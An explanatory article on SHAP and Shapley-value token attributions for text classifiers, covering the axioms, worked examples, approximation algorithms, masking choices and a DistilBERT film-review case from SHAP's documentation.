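# Shapley-value token attributions in SHAP and how they are combined into word importance for a whole dataset

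## Shapley values and additive explanations of text

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model, and also the name of a widely used Python library. Applied to a text classifier, SHAP gives each piece of the input text a positive or negative number. These numbers add up exactly to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output with none of the text. The rule for computing them comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the rule into a general framework for explaining models. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a review of SHAP's variants and their use on language, counted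 about 6,900 papers citing the 2017 paper by May 2022, nearly half of them from 2021.

### Tokens, outputs and credit

A text classifier reads a text as a sequence of tokens, produced by a program called a tokenizer. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word such as "film" whole but may split a rarer one such as "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". It treats punctuation marks as tokens too. The classifier computes a score for each label from this sequence. For a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, the score might be the probability p that the review is positive.

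Probabilities are awkward to divide among words because they must stay between 0 and 1, so a word that raises the probability a lot from 0.5 can barely raise it from 0.98. Explanations therefore often use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher values mean a higher probability of "positive review".

Take the three-word review "not good film", and suppose that each word is one token. To find out what each token contributes, one can hide some of the tokens, run the classifier on what remains and write down the output. A set of tokens left visible is a coalition, and the rule that gives each coalition its number is the value function, written v. Three tokens make eight coalitions. Suppose an imaginary classifier returns these outputs:

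| Visible tokens | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −1 | 0.27 |
| good | +3 | 0.95 |
| film | 0 | 0.50 |
| not, good | −2 | 0.12 |
| not, film | −1 | 0.27 |
| good, film | +3 | 0.95 |
| not, good, film | −2 | 0.12 |

The classifier handles negation sensibly. It scores "good" alone as strongly positive and "not" alone as mildly negative, and it scores the two together lower than "not" alone. The full review scores −2, and the task is to divide that score among its three words.

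Two obvious ways of dividing the model's output of −2 among the tokens give scores that don't add up to it. Scoring each token by the output it produces alone gives −1 for "not", +3 for "good" and 0 for "film", a total of +2, because this method leaves out the joint effect of "not" and "good". Deleting each token from the full review and recording the change gives −5 for "not" (the output would have been +3 without it), −1 for "good" and 0 for "film". The total is −6 because the joint effect is counted in full for both words.

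### The calculation

Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time and credit each with the change it causes on arrival. That change, the player's marginal contribution, depends on who is already there, so the calculation runs through every possible order of joining and takes the average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a text with M tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

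$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big)$$

where π runs over all M! orders and P is the set of tokens that come before i in that order.

An order of joining is a different thing from word order. In the order "good, not, film" the word "good" becomes visible first, but every visible word keeps its place in the sentence, and the classifier never reads "good not film". With three tokens there are six orders:

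| Order of joining | Output, step by step | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | 0, −1, −2, −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | 0, −1, −1, −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | 0, +3, −2, −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| good, film, not | 0, +3, +3, −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| film, not, good | 0, 0, −1, −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| film, good, not | 0, 0, +3, −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| Sum | | −18 | +6 | 0 |
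| Sum divided by 6 | | **−3** | **+1** | **0** |

The attributions are −3 for "not", +1 for "good" and 0 for "film", and they add up to −2.

Many orders repeat the same comparison. "Good" arrives to an empty text both in "good, not, film" and in "good, film, not", and its contribution is +3 each time. Grouping such repeats gives the subset form of the formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

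Here N is the set of all tokens, S runs over every coalition without token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction is the share of all token orders in which exactly the members of S precede i, since the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i and the remaining tokens in (M−|S|−1)! ways after it.

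"Good" has four such coalitions. It contributes +3 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), −1 to "not" (weight 1/6), +3 to "film" (weight 1/6) and −1 to "not, film" (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 1 − 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1, as before.

The Shapley value of +1 for "good" will probably confuse a reader who sees it in a coloured display of the review, because the review is negative and "good" is part of what makes it negative. The value is positive because "good" raises the output by 3 in the half of the orders where it is added before "not", and lowers it by 1 in the half where it is added after, which averages to +1. In the sentence as written, "good" does lower the output, since deleting it raises the log-odds from −2 to −1. So the sign of a Shapley value need not match the effect of the word in the text that the model read. The average includes texts that nobody wrote, such as "good film",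 and gives them as much weight as the rest.

The attributions also depend on the scale. The same calculation on the probabilities in the table, instead of the log-odds, gives about −0.53 for "not" and +0.15 for "good". The signs are the same, but the attribution for "not" is more than 3.5 times as large as the one for "good", compared with three times on the log-odds scale.

### Four axioms

The usual argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once. All four assume that the empty coalition has value 0, so for a text model one first subtracts the output for the empty text from every other output. In the example, that output is already 0.

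**Efficiency** means that the attributions add up to the value of the full coalition. For "not good film", −3 + 1 + 0 = −2. Both simple rules above violate this condition.

Under the **symmetry** axiom, two tokens get the same attribution if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. In "a dull, dull film", a classifier that only counts words responds identically to either "dull", so both get the same score. A classifier that uses word position may respond to them differently, in which case the axiom does not apply. Near-synonyms such as "good" and "fine" can also get different scores, because the axiom concerns the tokens' effect on the classifier's output and not their meaning.

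Under the **dummy** property, a token that doesn't change the output in any coalition gets a value of 0. "Film" is such a token here, since adding it doesn't change the output in any of the four cases. If it changed the output in just one of them, its value would not be 0.

**Additivity.** When two value functions are added, their attributions add too. Suppose a website sums the log-odds from two review classifiers, and "good" in a given review has an attribution of +1 under one and +2 under the other. Its attribution under the summed log-odds is +3. A probability computed from that sum is a different value function, so its attributions have to be calculated separately.

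Shapley's own 1953 list was shorter. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three axioms, one of which combines efficiency and the dummy condition.

The example shows why the four conditions allow only one answer. The table of eight outputs is the sum of three pieces: −1 whenever "not" is visible, +3 whenever "good" is visible, and a further −4 whenever both are. The −4 is the interaction effect, the part of the joint result that the separate effects do not explain (−2 is 4 less than −1 + 3). Each piece can be treated as a separate game. In the −1 game only "not" makes any difference, so by the dummy condition the other tokens get 0, and by efficiency "not" gets the full −1. The same reasoning gives "good" +3 in the second game. In the −4 game "not" and "good" are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require −2 each. By additivity, each token's values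 from the three games are then summed: −1 − 2 = −3 for "not", and 3 − 2 = +1 for "good". Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which works the same way because any value function on any number of tokens can be split into pieces of this kind.

The equal split of the −4 is the step to be wary of. A linguist would say that "not" acts on "good" and might attribute the whole reversal to "not". Symmetry rules that out, because in the −4 game neither word has any effect without the other. Symmetry is a reasonable convention for dividing a payment between partners, but it is more doubtful as an account of how negation works in a sentence.

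### From Shapley to SHAP

Researchers used Shapley values to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. Mosca and colleagues trace the idea to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already developed a sampling method for explaining individual predictions.

Lundberg and Lee began from the form that an explanation takes. They treated the explanation as a small model in its own right, a linear function of which tokens are visible:

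$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Each z′ is 1 if its token is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The constant φ₀ is the base value, the model's output with every token hidden. When every token is visible, the output in the formula equals the base value plus the sum of the attributions, and every SHAP display is based on this identity. Mosca and colleagues give the example "Sorry! I wish that went better", for which a sentiment model has a base value of 0.5 and an output of 0.29, so the word scores must add up to −0.21.

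The small model matches the classifier exactly on the empty text and the full text, but it can be far off when only some of the words are present. For "good film" the formula gives 0 + 1 + 0 = +1, while the classifier outputs +3. For "not film" it gives −3, while the classifier outputs −1. An attribution is therefore a share of one particular output, and a poor prediction of what the classifier would return if someone edited the text.

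Six existing methods turned out to produce explanations of this linear form. Three were earlier applications of Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, and two techniques that pass credit backwards through a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one explanation of this form has three properties:

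- Local accuracy: base value and attributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets 0, so a review without the word "terrible" gets no score for "terrible".
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a token's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution does not fall. Were "good" alone worth +4 in place of +3, with its effect after "not" unchanged, its attribution would go from +1 to +1.5.

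The one explanation is the Shapley value, and the proof uses a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985. Any of the six methods that departs from Shapley values therefore violates local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem applies only once the value function is fixed, and Sarpong and Commey stress that it leaves this choice open. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the visible features. If the only visible token is "good" in second place, this is the model's average output over all texts with "good" in that position, weighted by how likely each text is. Nobody can compute this average for real language. In practice, software deletes the hidden tokens or replaces them with a neutral token, and the attributions depend on which it does. A word's Shapley value is therefore unique only for a given method of hiding the other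 words.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley formula does. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only fever or only cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is +1, the average of the +5 it contributes when added first and the −3 when added second. In another story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together earned a dollar for each correct answer in the highest score. The Shapley split of the five dollars is 3, 2 and 0. The most common answers, from 30 online participants for the first story and 52 for the second, matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT. This is decent evidence that people find the division fair when they know the payoff for every coalition and there are two or three players. A reader of a film review coloured by SHAP values knows neither the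 value function nor the outputs for the other coalitions, and has perhaps two hundred tokens to look at.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each token is either visible or hidden, so M tokens form 2^M coalitions. Every coalition's output has a positive weight in the formula, and for an arbitrary model it cannot be inferred from the other coalitions' outputs. An exact calculation therefore needs all 2^M outputs, though the same outputs can be reused for every token in the text. At a thousand outputs a second, this takes about 17 minutes for 20 tokens, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

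SHAP's *Exact explainer* goes through every coalition. Its documentation says it saves time by ordering the coalitions so that as few inputs as possible change from one to the next. Even so, SHAP's developers recommend it only for fewer than about 15 features. Some models have shortcuts. If a classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word it finds, the attributions are those weights, and Sarpong and Commey describe an algorithm that computes exact attributions for ensembles of decision trees in a manageable time. Neural networks that read words in context have no such shortcut in general.

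One way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders in which tokens join a coalition and average each token's marginal contributions over those orders. KernelSHAP instead draws random coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for them. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every coalition.

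In a 2025 comparison by Witter and colleagues, which *PolySHAP* (2026) cites, KernelSHAP and the sampling of orders were still among the four most accurate estimators. *PolySHAP* improves on both by adding feature-interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, classified 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they then estimate the Shapley values. More samples bring an estimate closer to the Shapley value of the chosen game, but they do not correct a poor choice of how to hide words. For text, SHAP's default method also averages only over orders that add the tokens of a phrase consecutively, a restriction that Fulop (2024) formalizes in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

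### One prediction and a whole dataset

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each covers a single prediction. The players were the three tokens of one review, and the values −3, +1 and 0 divide up one output. People who build or audit a classifier usually want to know something broader, such as which words it relies on across thousands of reviews. For that, they need dataset-wide importance, which is one number for each word.

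In a table of patients or loans, combining local attributions into dataset-wide importance is fairly natural because every row has the same columns, so "age" is the same player each time. Texts have no shared columns, and the fifth token of one review has nothing to do with the fifth token of the next. However, a token type, such as the string "good", can recur across texts, and each appearance in a particular text is an occurrence. SHAP scores occurrences, so scoring a type requires collecting its occurrences from different texts and combining their attributions.

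Those attributions can differ a great deal. Suppose the dataset also contains the two-word review "good film", and the classifier gives the outputs already in the table, which are 0 for no tokens, +3 for "good", 0 for "film" and +3 for both. "Good" gets +3 in this review and +1 in "not good film". The average is +2, which is not its score in either review. The axioms don't justify this average, because additivity applies to two value functions over the same set of tokens, such as two classifiers applied to one review, and these two reviews contain different tokens.

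Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which avoids combining local scores. It defines a single game for the whole dataset, in which a coalition's value is the model's predictive performance with only those features available. SAGE scores measure how much each feature contributes to that performance. An average of local attributions measures how far a word moves the output, whether the model is right or wrong, so a word that regularly pushes a classifier towards wrong predictions can still rank high. Even a sound dataset-wide score may not identify which words a model could do without. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms hold but the scores are a bad guide to choosing features.

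## One film review explained by SHAP

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, runs the same kind of calculation as the "not good film" example, but with a real classifier instead of an imaginary one, on reviews from the film site IMDB. The first reviewer loves science fiction and "tried to like this", but objects to "cheap cardboard sets", "stilted dialogues" and "painfully one-dimensional characters". The example keeps only the first 500 characters of each review, so the text stops inside a parenthesis, just after the reviewer concedes that some people think *Babylon 5* "is good sci-fi".

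The classifier mistakenly gives this review a 0.924 probability of being positive, though hardly anyone would read it as praise. The largest attribution, +0.268, goes to the "good" near the end, which is part of an opinion that the reviewer ascribes to other people. The attribution measures the classifier's response to the word, regardless of what the reviewer meant by it. It helps explain the mistake here because it suggests that the classifier treated "good" as praise despite the context.

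### From the text to the numbers

The classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words in English text. This copy was trained further on SST-2, a collection of phrases and sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. Most of these phrases and sentences are much shorter than a 500-character excerpt.

The tokenizer cuts the excerpt into 127 tokens. "Good" stays whole, while "underfunded" becomes three pieces.

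SHAP's text masker then writes out the text for each coalition, keeping the visible tokens and replacing each hidden token with a stand-in. By default, the stand-in is the tokenizer's own mask token, which for DistilBERT is [MASK], the blank that the model learned to fill in. If the tokenizer has no mask token, the masker uses "..." instead. Users can choose another stand-in, and they can let a single one replace a whole run of hidden tokens.

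The masker produces one text with blanks for each coalition, so "there is no expectation averaging" (SHAP documentation). The model's output on that text replaces the average in Lundberg and Lee's definition.

The classifier scores each masked text. The explainer, the part of the library that decides which coalitions to try, turns the scores into attributions. It does not compute a separate attribution for every token, so the display shows some phrases, such as "cheap cardboard sets,", as one block with one total.

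The base value for this review is 0.437, the classifier's output with all 127 tokens hidden. The attributions add up to the remaining 0.487.

The base value varies between reviews because it is the model's output for a row of [MASK] tokens, and the length of the row depends on the review. For the second review in the example, it is 0.461. The *text plot* page of SHAP's documentation uses the same classifier on other reviews and gets base values equivalent to probabilities between 0.10 and 0.33. The code on that page pads every text to 500 tokens without setting the classifier to ignore the padding, which may explain the difference.

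A row of masks is not necessarily neutral either. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from shapiq, a second library for Shapley values, uses a DistilBERT trained on IMDB reviews and subtracts the score of the fully masked text from every other score. After the subtraction, "I really loved this amazing film" scores +0.472 and "This movie was terrible and boring" scores −1.521. The two sentences are about equally emphatic, so the model probably scored the fully masked text as fairly positive. That would explain why the words in the first sentence get small values, with +0.156 for "amazing", +0.147 for "loved" and +0.137 for "really".

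### Reading the colours and the force plot

SHAP prints the review with a coloured background. Red marks tokens that raise the output, here the probability of the label "positive", and blue marks tokens that lower it. If the user had asked for the label "negative", every attribution would have the opposite sign and the colours would swap. Clicking on a block displays its total attribution.

The force plot above the text is a horizontal bar on the scale of the model's output. Red blocks push the output up from the left, blue blocks push it down from the right, and they meet at the model's actual output. The length of each block is the size of its attribution. In this review, the red blocks add up to about 0.95 and the blue ones to about 0.46, so together they raise the output from 0.437 to 0.924.

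The blocks in the bar are shares of one difference, laid end to end. They do not trace a series of classifier outputs, and the ends of the bar are not outputs either. This bar runs from just below 0 to almost 1.4, with an axis tick at 1.3, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

The static versions of SHAP's plots can be unreadable for languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, plotted 200 words each in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian with the default settings and ran text-recognition software on the labels. The character error rates ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 because the plots reversed the letters and, in the Arabic-based scripts, separated joined letters. The attributions themselves were correct. A 2026 update of Matplotlib, the plotting library SHAP uses, fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian, but it also reversed the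 labels of anyone who had already adopted the usual workaround, without raising an error.

### Probability or log-odds

The documentation explains the same review a second time in log-odds. The base value becomes −0.253 and the output 2.501, which are the two earlier probabilities converted to log-odds. The attributions change in more than scale. The explainer left different phrases undivided in the two runs, so some of the probability figures below are sums of the values for smaller blocks.

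| Words | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| good (near the end) | +0.268 | +1.422 |
| it is to good | +0.102 | +1.448 |
| as Babylon 5 is | +0.068 | +1.206 |
| but | +0.055 | +0.760 |
| think | +0.006 | −0.090 |
| characters cannot be overcome with | −0.019 | −0.661 |
| cheap cardboard sets, | −0.022 | −0.609 |
| is (near the end) | −0.028 | +0.078 |
| who | −0.049 | −0.343 |

"Who" is the most negative block in the review on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, it ranks twelfth among the negative blocks, and the complaint about cardboard sets counts for nearly twice as much. "Think" and the last "is" change sign between the two scales. The blue total is about half the red total in probability (0.46 against 0.95) and about three quarters of it in log-odds (7.78 against 10.53), so the reviewer's complaints are more prominent in the log-odds display.

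Converting outputs from one scale to the other preserves their order but can change the order of the attributions. This is because each attribution is an average of many differences between outputs, and the conversion stretches some differences more than others.

Suppose a token makes two equally weighted contributions. In one coalition it raises the log-odds from 0 to 1, and in the other it lowers them from 5 to 3, so its average contribution is −0.5. In probability, the same two changes are +0.23 and −0.04, which average about +0.10. The token therefore counts against a positive prediction in log-odds but for it in probability, even though the classifier is the same. Something like this presumably happened to "think".

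The documentation gives two reasons for preferring log-odds. The first is that SHAP explanations "operate best in additive feature spaces" and probabilities are not additive. This is a fair reason, since independent pieces of evidence do add up in log-odds. The second, that the conversion makes the attributions add up correctly to the output, is mistaken, because the attributions in probability also add up, from 0.437 to 0.924, as the efficiency axiom requires on any scale.

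Log-odds are therefore better for showing what the classifier uses as evidence, while probabilities are better for explaining the figure of 0.924 itself. Passing the classifier directly to SHAP, as the example does at first, gives probabilities, so a user who wants log-odds has to request them.

### The test on "I like this movie."

The documentation then shows a manual test of the masker on the sentence "I like this movie." The classifier gives the full sentence log-odds of 5.16, a probability of 0.994. With "like" and "this" hidden, the default masker produces "I [MASK] [MASK]movie." and the log-odds fall to 0.60, a probability of 0.65. A second masker, which replaces both hidden words with a single "...", produces "I ...movie." The classifier gives that text log-odds of 4.22, a probability of 0.985.

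So hiding the same two words lowers the classifier's output by 4.56 in one case and 0.94 in the other, even though the classifier, the sentence and the coalition are the same. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that the prediction depends mostly on "like this", while someone who saw only the second would conclude that it hardly depends on those words.

The second masker uses a different stand-in from the first, and it puts only one stand-in in place of two words. The example does not separate the effects of these two changes. The figures 4.56 and 0.94 are each a single difference, whereas a Shapley value is an average of such differences. A masker that changes the differences also changes their average.

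Each masker compares the sentence with a different alternative, and an attribution is always relative to that alternative, so neither figure is the true one. "I ...movie." looks like something a person might type, trailing off, and the classifier scores it as very positive although it contains no word of praise. "I [MASK] [MASK]movie." contains symbols that no reviewer uses. A full statement of the attribution for "good" is therefore "+1.42 in log-odds, with [MASK] replacing hidden tokens."

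### The objection that masked texts are unnatural

Many researchers see a deeper problem than the choice between two stand-ins. A classifier learns from complete sentences, but SHAP explains it using its outputs for masked text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that these outputs show how this particular model responds when tokens change. But they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If that data contained no masked text, the output for masked text depends heavily on chance factors, such as the random numbers used to start training.

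The example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking an input's only word always leaves [MASK], so every explanation compares the word's score with the score of [MASK], which the classifier was never trained to predict.

One response is to look for the way of removing tokens that disturbs the model least. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT classifiers and ten classifiers based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI (a set of sentence pairs). They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways, and measured the loss of accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Replacing tokens with [MASK] and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. On SST-2, deleting tokens from RoBERTa's input lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than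 blocking attention did. With BERT on the same dataset, replacing the vectors that represent the tokens with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using [MASK].

This supports SHAP's default for models like DistilBERT, whose pretraining text regularly contained [MASK], but not for the large language models behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token for such models too, and argues that this cancels a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. In *ICE*, however, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that masking makes these models produce degenerate outputs, so they chose other methods.

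A language model could fill the hidden positions with plausible words instead of leaving them blank. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested this on single words. They compared deleting a word with averaging over BERT's ten likeliest replacements for it, and found no evidence that the replacements gave better explanations on three datasets. One cause is that some words are easy to predict from their context. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The likeliest replacement is therefore the word itself, so the classifier's output barely changes and "stepping" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it.

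An earlier study had favoured replacement, but Pham and colleagues traced that result to its test. The test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions, which gave an advantage to explanations made the same way. When Pham and colleagues scored the explanations by deleting words instead, replacement came last.

Computing Shapley values requires hiding many words at once. In the same study, deleting a single word lowered accuracy on the film-review sentences by 3.5 points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4 points. BERT's replacements did slightly but consistently improve the explanations of LIME, which also hides many words at once, in tests that removed the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier. They did not bring the explanations closer to the words that people had highlighted.

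*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compared two ways to replace removed words when computing Shapley values. One used words from randomly chosen texts, and the other used words that fit the context according to a language model. For BERT, the random words gave better explanations on SST-2, Yelp reviews and SNLI, although they often made the sentence nonsensical.

An example from the same paper shows how a replacement word can mislead even when it fits the sentence. The classifier labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one coalition, "plot" and "confusing" are hidden, and the language model fills the gaps to produce "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gives a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" changes the text to "plot is fun but brief", and the probability drops to 0.03. "Plot" therefore seems to be strong evidence against a negative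 label, but the drop is partly due to the removal of "practice", which this classifier treats as more negative than "plot".

To correct for this, Lu gives less weight to texts in which the filler alone points to one label, which improved both versions. A language model with extra training on the task's texts also produced much better fillers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lu judged the explanations by deleting words or replacing them with padding, which also produces unnatural texts.

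Hase and colleagues instead changed the classifier by training it on masked text as well. They added a second copy of every training example, with the same label and at least half its tokens hidden at random. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of hiding tokens almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes similar training, also to make masked text familiar to the model.

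This is the most direct answer to the objection, and it works well when building a classifier with explanations planned from the start. It does not help audit a classifier that someone else has already put into use, because the retrained model is a different model and its attributions may not hold for the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, adjust the model's scores without changing the model. They observe that masking often pushes predictions towards one particular label. Their method, MCal, learns a linear correction that makes the predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. For two labels, the correction consists of six numbers. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, support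 this approach theoretically by showing that badly calibrated probabilities can bias perturbation-based explanations.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, tables and exam questions, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B for the questions, and report that it reduced bias towards one label in all three areas. They used only brain scans to measure whether SHAP's explanations improved. For text, they give one example, explained with LIME, in which the correction gave more weight to "hematuria", a telling symptom in the question. The example is promising, but it does not show whether MCal improves SHAP's explanations of text.

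The choice of removal method can also decide whether an explanation passes a test. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. In their example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" are the top words of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". The pair beat 92% of the random selections when the other words were deleted, but 68% when they were replaced with words from other texts.

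Across seven language models and four tasks, switching between deletion and replacement changed the verdict on an explanation in 5 of 28 cases. In the most extreme case, the share of random selections that the explanation beat fell from 86% to 43%. Replacement was not always the stricter method. On IMDB reviews, most models did better with it, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. The explanations in this study came from attention weights and gradients, not from SHAP. But SHAP has to hide words to compute its scores, so the same problem arises earlier, when the scores are computed.

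Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods' results and treating any gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. The same advice is easy to follow with SHAP, because adding a second stand-in takes one extra line of code. The documentation's explainer took two and a half minutes for twenty reviews, so running it once with [MASK] and once with "..." would take about five minutes.

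## How a phrase's score is divided among its words

The science-fiction review has 127 tokens, too many for an exact calculation, so SHAP uses a shortcut. Its default for text is the *Partition explainer*, which arranges the tokens in a tree. The whole text is at the top and splits into two parts, each of which splits in two again, and so on down to single tokens. The explainer scores the large parts first and works down towards the words. If it reaches its limit before it has separated the words of a phrase, it has a score only for the whole phrase and divides that score equally among the phrase's tokens.

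A word's attribution can be that word's own measured effect, an equal share of a phrase's score, or a mixture of the two, and the list of attributions does not show which.

### Four outputs at each split

Suppose the tree for "not good film", which SHAP's text masker supplies, first joins "not" and "good", and then joins that phrase to "film". The steps below follow the explainer's source code, *_partition.py*, as of June 2024. SHAP's documentation from June 2026 describes the same method and lists the same settings.

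The explainer starts with the outputs for the empty text and the full text, here 0 and −2. To split a phrase into its two parts, it runs the classifier on two new texts. One adds only the left part to whatever is already visible, and the other adds only the right part. The explainer then has outputs for four cases: neither part visible, only the left, only the right, and both.

At the top split, the output is 0 with neither part visible, −2 with only "not good", 0 with only "film" and −2 with both. "Not good" therefore lowers the output by 2 whether "film" is hidden or visible, and "film" has no effect whether "not good" is hidden or visible. Each part has two differences, and each difference gets a weight of 1/2.

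The explainer then opens "not good" twice, once in each context. The weights halve again, to 1/4:

| Context | Neither | "Not" only | "Good" only | Both | Effects of "not" | Effects of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" hidden | 0 | −1 | +3 | −2 | −1, −5 | +3, −1 |
| "film" visible | 0 | −1 | +3 | −2 | −1, −5 | +3, −1 |

The four effects of "not" add up to −12, so their average is −3. The four effects of "good" add up to +4, so their average is +1. These averages equal the exact Shapley values only because "film" never affects the output. In general, the tree gives different numbers because it excludes some of the orders in which words can be added. "Not, film, good" and "good, film, not" are excluded because they put "film" between the two words of the phrase, which leaves four of the six orders. In a tree over M tokens, each of the M−1 splits can add its left or right part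 first, which allows 2^(M−1) orders. For ten tokens, that is 512 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, wrote the calculation as one recursive formula:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2\\[6pt] \dfrac{1}{|T|}\Big(v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)\Big) & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole}\end{cases}$$

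Here T is the current phrase, T₁ is the part of it that contains token i, and Q is the set of visible tokens outside it. At the start, T is the whole text and Q is empty. The upper line averages over the two contexts. The lower line applies to single tokens and to phrases that the explainer never splits, and its factor 1/|T| divides the score equally among the phrase's tokens.

In an evenly branching tree over eight tokens, the formula uses eight contexts for the first token, because its neighbour, the next pair and the other half of the text are each either visible or hidden as a whole block. An exact Shapley value would use all 128 contexts.

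Many people use this method, but relatively few had examined it. Fulop knew of no earlier study of the explainer's logic in 2024, and Rashid and colleagues knew of no earlier publication of the formula.

### The limit of 500 model calls

By default, the explainer can call the classifier up to 500 times per text. It uses two calls on the empty text and the full text, and two more each time it opens a phrase, so it can make at most 249 openings. That is too few for a text of 127 tokens, because a phrase needs a separate opening for every context, and the number of contexts doubles at each level of the tree.

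To set its progress bar, the code estimates that a complete run on M tokens takes (M−1)M calls. That is 462 calls for 22 tokens and 506 for 23, so by this estimate the budget runs out at about 23 tokens. The estimate is slightly too high for an evenly branching tree. Rashid and colleagues count two calls for the top split plus four times the calls for a tree one level shallower, because each of the two halves has two contexts. By their count, 16 tokens need 170 calls and 32 need 682. The budget just covers 26 tokens, which need 490 calls, but not 27, which need 522.

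Lopsided trees require far more calls. If every split separates a single token from all the rest, a complete run takes 2^M − 2 calls, so even a nine-token sentence exceeds the budget. SHAP's documentation accordingly describes the number of calls as quadratic in the number of tokens only for balanced trees. Rashid and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is consistent with this because they measure it against the depth of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of tokens.

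A complete run on the 127-token review would need about 10,800 calls even with a balanced tree, more than twenty times the budget. At the speed of the documentation's example, it would take nearly three minutes, which is acceptable for one disputed prediction but too slow for a dataset of many thousands of reviews.

The explainer therefore has to choose which phrases to open. It keeps a queue of unopened phrases, each paired with a context, and always takes the one with the largest effect multiplied by its weight. When explaining several labels at once, it uses the largest effect on any of them. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of model calls, since most go to the parts of the text that affect the output, but it has two weaknesses.

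Halving the weight at each level favours large parts of the text over small phrases deep in the tree. A phrase six levels down has a weight of 1/64, so an effect of 2 there has a priority of about 0.03. An effect of 0.1 just below the top has a priority of 0.05, so it goes first.

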